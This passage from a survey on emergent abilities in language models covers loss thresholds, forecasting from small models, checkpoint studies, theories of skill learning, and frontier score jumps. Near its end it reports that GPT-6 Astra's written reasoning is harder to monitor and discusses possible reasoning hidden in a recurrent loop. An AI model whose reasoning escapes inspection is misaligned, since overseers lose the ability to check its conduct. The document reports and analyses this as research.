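so smaller models fail and larger ones succeed. With more training text, the crossing moves to a smaller size. Meta's LLaMA models fit this picture, since the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

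Loss thresholds therefore support the claim that some abilities begin at a definite point, but weaken the claim that size is responsible. Scores also rise gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The evidence covers only two kinds of task, since two of the four tests are collections of exam questions and the other two are GSM8K and its Chinese translation. Loss values also depend on the training text and how software divides it into tokens, so 2.2 has no special meaning for other models.

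### Forecasting a threshold from smaller models

Thresholds would matter less to the argument about unpredictability if researchers could predict them. Snell and colleagues tried to do this in the hardest case, where every available model still performs at the level of guessing. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models rose above guessing at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in a prompt, and with more fine-tuning examples the rise came at an even higher loss.

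They first describe the score by a line that is flat and then bends:

score = *B* + *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0)

Here *L* is a model's loss, *B* is the starting score, *A* is the slope after the bend, and *E* is the loss at which the bend occurs. They then fine-tune small models on different numbers of examples, *D*, and fit a curve to the way the bend moves:

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)ᵃ + *C*

Researchers can predict where a model without fine-tuning will start to succeed by extending this curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

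To test the method, Snell and colleagues fitted it to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved at different points in its training. They then compared the forecasts with results from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, and all four forecasts were. By leaving out the later versions of the small model, they also measured how far ahead the method works:

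| Test | Training compute at the threshold, relative to the most heavily trained model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, on whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

With less data than this, forecasts generally failed, and one on GSM8K failed even though the forecasts on either side of it succeeded. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA 2, whose largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. They forecast that the ability would appear once the loss had fallen by another 0.15, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters. On that scale, an error of 0.1 corresponds to more than a doubling in size, so a margin of 0.1 is fairly generous. They could not check the forecast because that would have required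 a larger model trained on the same data.

Still, the four successes are direct evidence that small models can contain information about a later ability even when they perform no better than guessing. They do not show whether the ability is already present. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out something the small model has already learned or speeds up a change it would otherwise undergo later.

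An ability is easier to forecast once some models have begun to show it. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but those smaller models already showed some success.

### Why test scores are hard to forecast

A different problem affects multiple-choice tests, even those with smooth metrics. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how scores are calculated, using five model families and twelve well-known tests. The calculation starts with the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. Software then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The model gets a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

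At each stage, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Only 40% did after the rescaling, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The pattern was similar on other tests.

The rescaling makes scores much harder to predict because it makes them depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40%. It gets the point if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has all the remaining 60%. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probability of every wrong option on each question. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out the fluctuations in these probabilities.

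The Brier score has the same weakness, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this score in 2023, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared. The later result shows that a continuous metric can still be unpredictable. It also suggests caution about the thresholds that Du and colleagues found with the Brier score, since changes in the probabilities of the wrong options can hide progress on the right one.

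### How often do forecasts work?

A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than its performance on a single task. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues found a regular relationship between a model's loss and its average performance, but left forecasting performance on individual tasks to later work.

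Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined each of the 46 tasks in that study separately. Only 18, or 39%, improved along the simple curve that such forecasts assume. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or rose along an S-shaped curve that is hard to predict from its flat early part.

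Details of the experiment also mattered. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA gave an irregular curve in one group's results and a clean one in the other's, though the groups differed in model design, how they presented the questions and the number of answer options. The text used to measure loss could also change the conclusion. Models trained on C4, a collection of web text, seemed to improve faster on a reading test than models trained on a rival collection when loss was measured on one text, but slower when it was measured on another.

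The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one simple type of curve, so the other 61% aren't necessarily unpredictable. Some tasks may also have failed to fit because the range of models was too narrow. One group's results on the BoolQ test showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, and a trend appeared when the models covered a wider range. Still, the figure is evidence that smooth loss doesn't guarantee smooth progress on each task. A task that departs from the curve doesn't necessarily show an emergent ability, since some of the departures were declines in performance.

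### Equal loss and equal ability

More recent work supports comparing models by loss instead of size, within limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their sizes, designs and training settings differ. This broadens Du and colleagues' finding, but it only helps to compare models once their abilities are known. Knowing that two models with a loss of 2.0 will perform alike isn't enough to predict what a model with a loss of 1.8 will be able to do.

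Lourie, Cho and colleagues also found that comparisons across sizes can go wrong when researchers try too few combinations of the settings chosen before training, such as the step size. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. Small models are therefore harder to train well. With only four combinations at each size, the researchers saw no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately forecast the loss of a model several times larger than those used to fit it.

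The experiment measured loss rather than abilities, and its largest model had only 268 million parameters. But if researchers train small models with poor settings, they will underestimate what those models can do, and part of the apparent benefit of size will come from better training.

### Continuous or predictable?

The metric argument is mainly about whether abilities improve continuously, so that a small increase in size brings only a small change in performance. Wei and colleagues also considered whether anyone could predict an ability from smaller models alone. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo called the improvements in GPT-3's arithmetic both continuous and predictable. They measured all four models and did not forecast the largest one's score from the other three, so their tests support continuity better than predictability.

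A sudden change in a score can still be predictable if accuracy per token follows a known trend, but small errors in forecasting that accuracy compound as answers get longer. If the forecast is 95% per token and the true figure is 90%, the predicted success rate on ten-token answers is about 60%, while the actual rate is about 35%. On hundred-token answers, the predicted rate is about 0.6% and the actual rate about 0.003%.

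A curve can also be perfectly continuous and give almost no warning. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a family of formulas in which one power law passes smoothly into another. For an error rate *y* that depends only on model size *x*, a simple version is

*y* = *b* · *x*⁻ᶜ · (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))⁻ᶠ

where *b* and *c* describe the original trend, *d* is the size at which the trend changes, and *f* sets how gradual the change is. With *f* = 1, a model half the size of *d* already has an error rate a third below the original trend, so the bend is easy to see coming. With *f* = 0.1, the same model is only 0.01% below the trend, far too little to notice in a real test, while a model twice the size of *d* is 50% below it.

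Caballero and colleagues report that their full formula, which can also include training data and other variables, extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier formulas across a varied set of tasks. This is evidence that many bends are regular enough to describe. But a formula can locate a sharp bend only if some of the measured models are near or past it.

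## How abilities appear within a training run

Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, while it learns. All the checkpoints from one training run share a design, a parameter count and a source of training text. If an ability appears between two neighbouring checkpoints, researchers can compare the two networks part by part to find out what changed. They cannot do this with two finished models of different sizes, because the parts do not match up in the same way. A curve drawn across model sizes also cannot show what happens between two sizes, and each point on it usually comes from a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) likens the study of checkpoints to embryology and the study of finished models to anatomy.

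A single run shows how a network changes as it trains. To find the effect of its size, researchers have to compare many runs at several sizes.

### Induction heads and grokking

The best-known example in language models is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It continues sequences that have appeared earlier in the text. If "tion" followed "atten" earlier and "atten" appears again, the network predicts "tion". This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first gives each position information about the token just before it. The second attends to an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

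Kendiukhov reports that Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and measured how much better each one predicted tokens late in a text than early ones, which indicates how well a model uses earlier text. In every model with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed. It rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, in units of loss, and ended up about the same regardless of the model's size.

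Grokking is another kind of sudden change. Power and colleagues found it in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic with remainders. Hong and Hong (2025) recount in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that the networks first fitted their training examples almost perfectly while still guessing on new ones. Much later, they suddenly began to get the new ones right. Grokking therefore depends on a long period of training after the network has memorised its examples. Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so sudden changes in them probably need another explanation.

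### Many runs of the same size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers, with 200 runs at each size that differed only in their random seed. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the test used 40. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. As the models grew wider or deeper, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at one size.

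An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a successful run scores 90% on a test and a failed run scores 5%, and each doubling in size raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points:

| Relative size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Scores if one run is trained at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
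| 8 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average score rises by 17 points with each doubling of model size. The last column shows one of many possible outcomes, in which the ability seems to switch on at size 8. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump of 85 points, but the size at which it occurs depends on the random seeds. They also have a 41% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as size increases. There is a 59% chance that five runs of the smallest model would all fail, which could easily convince a researcher that a model of that size cannot learn the task.

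On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that performance jumped sharply across model sizes with one random seed and rose in nearly a straight line with another, using the same data and training settings. Reusing a seed does not make runs of different sizes comparable, because the starting weights it produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those in a large one.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure. The runs still formed two clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the two groups.

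Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output stage with random ones, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, the smaller model's runs split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models that scored near 0% had not learned to reply with one of the four options. All the larger model's runs scored around 25% or higher. The loss on the correct answers also split into two groups, while the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

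This experiment mainly measures how models learn an answer format, since few of the retrained models recovered much of their original knowledge. The runs also shared nearly all their pretraining, so they cannot show how much complete training runs would differ.

### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete training runs and looked inside the networks. They used models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and examined ten runs of each size with different seeds. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

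There were four tasks:

- copying a string that has already appeared once in the prompt
- completing a repeated word, as in the "atten" and "tion" example
- continuing a numbered list
- working out who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary.

For each task, the researchers gave the model a single prompt and counted the ability as present when the model assigned the correct next token the highest probability. Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, depending on their seed, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size learned the task at quite different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

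Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between two neighbouring checkpoints. A gap of 1,000 steps is 0.7% of the run. To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the last checkpoint without the ability to the first one with it:

1. They ran the later network on the prompt and recorded where each attention head looked.
2. They ran the earlier network on the same prompt but made one head look where its later version had looked. All the parameters stayed as they were.
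3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and repeated the test for every head.
4. They selected the 16 heads with the largest effects and changed all of them at once. (They left out heads that were merely shifting attention to the first token, a common default.)

Changing these heads recovered most of the later network's performance, and changing fewer recovered less. On the copying task, two of the heads attended almost evenly to the whole text in the earlier network. In the later network, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. The earlier network therefore already had most of what it needed to use the information, but its heads were not attending to the right tokens.

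This is causal evidence of an internal change, because supplying the new pattern changed the earlier network's behaviour. It also answers part of the metric argument, because the score is the probability of a single token. Early progress can still be hard to see, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold improvement but looks flat on a linear scale. Scores on different prompts for the same task also jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

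If heads are chosen by their effect on one prompt, some of them probably matter only for that prompt. Baherwani and colleagues checked this for copying in the largest models. Two prompts shared about six of their top 16 heads on average, when chance would give one or two, but in one of the seven runs they shared only two. So the prompts seem to use partly the same mechanism.

The models and tasks are also very small by current standards. A model with a trillion parameters is more than 2,000 times as large as the biggest in this experiment. All four tasks mostly require finding the right item in a short text. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

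### Why some patterns are hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks that have one. In one task, the model reads 16 bits and writes 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones, and the model has to discover which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps, one each time the model learned the right inputs for an output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct inputs, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task almost at once. These results are stronger evidence that little visible progress comes before the jump, because they measure loss, which would register even a rise from 0.01% to 1% in the chance of a correct answer.

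Longer inputs made the search harder. In another task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Without the nudge, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps on rows of 512 cells, but with it, learning began after about 100 steps.

Giving a network more attention heads generally helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so with more heads, one is more likely to find the right pattern early. If each head had a 2% chance of finding a pattern in a given stretch of training, the chance that at least one would find it would be 15% with eight heads and 73% with 64. This would explain how size can change the odds of success without changing what the network learns.

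Adding layers did not have the same effect. A one-layer network learned the 16-bit task, while networks with eight or twelve layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. On the task with rows of cells, deeper networks did better when they had to infer which of many rules applied. The parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily a network will learn a pattern.

### How many jumps add up to a smooth curve

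In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why a network's loss falls smoothly even if it learns individual abilities suddenly. They assume that predicting text requires a great many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given skill or not. In their model, the network learns the most useful skills first, and how often text requires each skill follows a power law.

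To derive the scaling law, number the skills from most to least used. The share of tokens that require skill *k* is

*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(α+1)) / *Z*

where α is a positive constant and *Z* makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that each token requires just one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those tokens from *b* to *a*. A network that has learned the first *n* skills then has an average loss of

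*L* = *a* + (*b* − *a*) · (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that require a skill the network lacks. For large *n* it is close to an integral, which gives

*L* − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) / (α*Z*) · *n*^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's total number of parameters *N*, so *L* − *a* is proportional to *N*^(−α). This is the familiar scaling law, in which *L* approaches *a* as *N* grows.

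With α = 1, for example, 61% of tokens require the first skill, 0.6% the tenth and 0.006% the hundredth. A network that has learned the first 10 skills lacks the one required for 5.8% of tokens. With 100 skills, that share falls to 0.6%, and with 1,000 to 0.06%. Learning the hundredth skill suddenly improves predictions of the few tokens that require it but barely changes the average loss.

Michaud and colleagues built a set of 500 artificial tasks with frequencies that follow a power law. Networks learned each task suddenly, at different network sizes or points in training, and the average loss fell roughly as the formula implies. The evidence from language models is much weaker. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the skills should fall with an exponent of 1.083. The researchers tried to identify skills by grouping tokens whose loss would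 respond similarly to changes in the parameters. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, and they estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This result is compatible with the theory, but the test was so imprecise that it could hardly have contradicted it. An exponent of 1.24 would imply that loss falls with an exponent of 0.24, nearly three times the measured value.

Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting each of these tokens draws on several skills. They acknowledge that assuming smooth learning might be simpler, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

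The theory also predicts that, if rarer skills take proportionally more steps to learn, the loss will fall with an exponent of α/(α + 1) as the number of steps grows, which is slower than its fall with the number of parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the loss usually falls faster with training steps than this. It proposes a "domino" alternative, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate, so the exponents for steps and parameters are equal. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that repeating text does not provide new rare skills, so a larger network gains less when its supply of different text is limited.

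### Percolation

Percolation theory, which studies how random links join into large clusters, suggests why a network might suddenly begin to generalise. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Each thing could have only some of its class's properties. The model learned the grammar after about 100 steps. After about 1,000, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon improved at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words.

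Learning which descriptions fit which things took longer, because the training text contained only a fraction of the valid pairs. One can picture each pair the model has seen as a link between a thing and a property. At first the links form many small clusters. Beyond a certain number of links, one large cluster appears, and the model can infer that a thing and a property go together because a chain of other pairs connects them. With *E* things and *K* properties, this happens at about

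√(*E* × *K*)

links. A class with 90 things and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, but the large cluster begins to form at only about 400. The cluster grows steadily from that point, so the theory predicts a sudden bend in performance and not a vertical jump.

The formula also implies that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the training needed to reach the bend. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found that the bend in the model's knowledge of descriptions moved as predicted. The model also reached 30% to 35% accuracy on descriptions, whereas memorising the pairs it had seen early in training would have given at most 20%. But the theory failed for unscrambling sentences with descriptions. The training needed for that ability grew as *K*^1.5, which the researchers cannot explain.

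Lubana and colleagues want to reserve "emergence" for cases where performance on a task improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve together, and the improvement coincides with the model learning a structure in the data that those tasks require. Like the definition by Krakauer and colleagues, this one requires evidence beyond test scores, though that evidence can come from well-chosen tests of whether the model has learned the structure, as well as from inside the network.

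*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation to explain why the frequencies of skills follow a power law, which Michaud and colleagues assume. In Brill's model, inputs that call for the same behaviour form clusters, and each cluster is a skill to learn. At the point where a giant cluster is about to form, the cluster sizes follow a power law. Past that point, one cluster dominates, and the network learns by gradually refining a single function. So whether a network learns in jumps may depend more on the data than on the network. The model predicts a scaling exponent α of 1 for complex data, far from the values of around 0.1 that researchers usually measure. However, Brill counts a network's effective degrees of freedom and does not establish how these relate to parameters.

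### The order in which skills appear

If networks learn the most useful skills first, different networks should learn them in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The study used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combinations of such tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, it recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed level.

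Abilities appeared in a similar order across models. The rank correlation between pairs of models, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. Combined tasks mostly came after their parts. But the agreement disappeared when the researchers measured each model against its own best score on a task. Part of the similarity may therefore reflect how hard it is to reach a given accuracy on each task rather than when learning takes place.

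Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training, without testing the model on that task. They used the model's internal representations to find related tasks and combined the accuracy curves of those tasks. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This result shows that related abilities develop together, but the predictions were not made in advance, because they used curves from the same run.

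Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, looked at what determines the order. They argue that a network tends to learn the skill with the highest value of

*p* / κ

where *p* is how often the data require the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given the skills the network already has. In a test with 64 artificial tasks of equal difficulty, the network learned the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. It learned each task abruptly, while the average loss fell over a period about 23 times as long as a typical task's drop.

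Other tasks built on one another. Networks learned the basic tasks first when the advanced ones were only slightly more common. When the advanced tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently without using the basic skills. Two networks of the same design can acquire the same ability by different mechanisms because their training data differed. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on large language models.

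### What small networks cannot learn

Some mechanisms require a minimum model size. A transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, one-layer models of any width never handled sums longer than those in their training. Successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers or two heads per layer. In a separate experiment on turning statements into questions, three-layer models applied no rule consistently, while most six-layer models applied the correct one every time. A few of the deeper models consistently applied a wrong rule.

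These thresholds are real changes in what a network can learn, but they occur at only a handful of layers or heads. In the addition experiments, they were well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Above the minimum, larger models learn the same patterns earlier and more reliably. In the Pythia experiments, some small models learned to copy while others of the same size did not. A small model that has learned to copy probably works more like a large model that has learned to than like one of its own size that has not. The mechanism changes during training, and the change is more likely in larger models.

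Nobody has shown whether this also holds for the abilities that distinguish the largest models, such as writing long programs. Ten failed runs of a small model would be weak evidence that it cannot learn something, because the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence level would take about 300 failed runs.

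## Jumps and trends in frontier systems

Outsiders can't train a frontier model repeatedly. They see one finished system at a time, along with the scores that its developer and a few independent testers publish. The developer usually keeps the model's size, training data and design secret, so outsiders have to use those scores to judge whether a new model differs sharply from earlier ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and its reported loop

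OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the news outlet The Information had reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. The report cited an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes OpenAI's response. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim's outlet asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to his statement.

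Several designs would fit what Pachocki wrote. Astra could have as many layers as GPT-4 and run them all twice, have half as many and run them four times, or be an ordinary transformer with no loop. His statement rules out a very deep loop, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside the company can convert the factor of two into a number of layers. If Astra does run its whole stack twice, the exponent that Schwethelm and colleagues measured in small models implies that the second pass would help about as much as having 1.4 times as many parameters, which would be useful but would hardly make Astra a new kind of system.

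OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filtering the training data and using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but gives no parameter count, amount of computation or architecture. Nvidia's chief executive mentioned training on about 100,000 of the company's Grace Blackwell chips, according to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's article. Without knowing how long the chips ran, one can't calculate the training compute.

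The system card also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. A deeper forward pass could have that effect, and the written reasoning of Thinking Machines' variable-loop model did get shorter as its rounds increased. But short reasoning is weak evidence of a loop, because it can have other causes. Raschka argues, in the part of his article that 机器之心 translates, that a stronger model needs less written reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model from the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody takes this as evidence that some of Sol's reasoning is hidden.

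### From 7.8% to 99.9%

Astra's most striking score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then reach it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so wasted moves lower it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which came out eight weeks earlier.

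The two models played under different conditions. Sol's score came from the standard agent program of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's staff changed both settings, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it (the summarising is called compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's 99.9% comes from a program with both changes.

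ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with the standard program and with the modified one, which it calls the Provider Adapter, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard program | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
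| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model's scores in this table range from 17.5% to 99.9%, so feedback outside the network makes a very large difference here. The two headline scores are 92 points apart, and the gap is still 55 points when both models use the standard program.

In the first row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so the model should have had little private reasoning to keep, but the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Compaction, or something else about how the adapter handles the history, probably matters at least as much as retained reasoning. It's unclear why the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

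Comparing Astra only with Sol makes the remaining step look more abrupt than it was, because an Anthropic model came between them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* supplies the earliest of these scores, and OpenAI's announcement supplies those for Sol and Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% |
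| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard program | 3 September | 62.7% |

The best score was already rising very fast before Astra appeared, by about 30 points in the 92 days from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 5. At that rate, Astra's further gain of 32.5 points would have taken 100 days, but it took 41. Astra was therefore about two months ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' measure. This figure is rough because the trend is based on only three earlier models over three months.

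The steps can also be compared by odds, the score divided by its distance from 100%, which suit quantities that follow an S-shaped curve. GPT-5.5's odds were about 0.004, Sol's 0.085 and Astra's 1.7. Each of OpenAI's two steps multiplied the odds by about 20, so on this scale the step to Astra is no larger than the one before it. This comparison is rough because the score isn't strictly a success rate. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in frontier capabilities, a description that fits the percentages better than the odds.

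### Recurrence, training data, the agent program and the metric

Nobody outside OpenAI has compared Astra with a version that lacks the reported loop. In controlled experiments, extra rounds brought gradual gains, so recurrence alone is unlikely to explain a 55-point rise, though it could have contributed.

Training data is a more plausible cause. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on earlier versions of the test, concluded that the knowledge covered in training still limited the reasoning of frontier systems. The scored games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones, so simple memorising is unlikely, but a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. OpenAI notes that its two changed settings do not specifically target the test, but this does not show what Astra practised on. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for reinforcement learning.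 Extensive practice at operating them might make a model better at puzzle games without any change in its size or design.

The agent program matters for weaker models too. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone round for ARC-AGI-3, which closed on 30 June 2026, with a small open model that writes and runs Python code as it plays. Astra can do the same when it has a place to run code. In a separate test with that setup, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

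The metric may also make the jump look more sudden. ARC Prize found an almost binary pattern in which a model plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game's mechanics. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even in games they could solve. If the pattern holds, steady improvement in working out rules would make the score in each game jump from very low to high. The average over all games would also jump if many of them were about equally hard. OpenAI shows one game in which no frontier model got past the first level with the standard program, while Sol solved all six levels with the modified one.

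Astra's notes come closest to the evidence about mechanism that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. While playing, Astra invented a shorthand that recorded the lengths of moving parts, the positions of controls and the order of planned moves. However, the notes are outside the network, and other models wrote similar ones that were less precise and dense. ARC Prize observed the notes but did not report altering them to see whether Astra's play changed. The shorthand is a good reason to look for a new representation inside the network, but nobody has yet published evidence of one.

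### One test and many

On broader tests, the same two OpenAI models look much closer. These are some of the results in OpenAI's announcement:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 65.1 | 67.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
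| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, recent software flaws only | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The announcement has about 40 rows of scores, so a reader who picks out the largest jumps will always find something dramatic. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the same point about BIG-Bench. Large jumps on single tests also happen at other companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4% on Terminal-Bench Science, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6%. A cause specific to Astra, such as a loop that only OpenAI uses, would not explain that increase.

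Aggregate scores also have weaknesses. A model that already scores 92.5% on a test can gain at most 7.5 points. An average can also hide a real change in one ability, as the average loss does. Raschka adds that testing every model in the same agent program may underestimate Astra, because companies train a model with one main program in mind. Still, the Intelligence Index barely moved even though it had plenty of room to rise.

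### A faster trend on the capability index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, beating the previous high of 169, set by Astra.

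At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about 4.3 months. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days (2.2 months) after Astra, about two months earlier than expected at that rate. Astra was also early. It scored 6.5 points more than Claude Fable 5, which had scored 162.5 in June, and that gain took 2.8 months instead of the expected 5.6. In the five months from June to November, the best score rose by 11.5 points, roughly twice the earlier rate.

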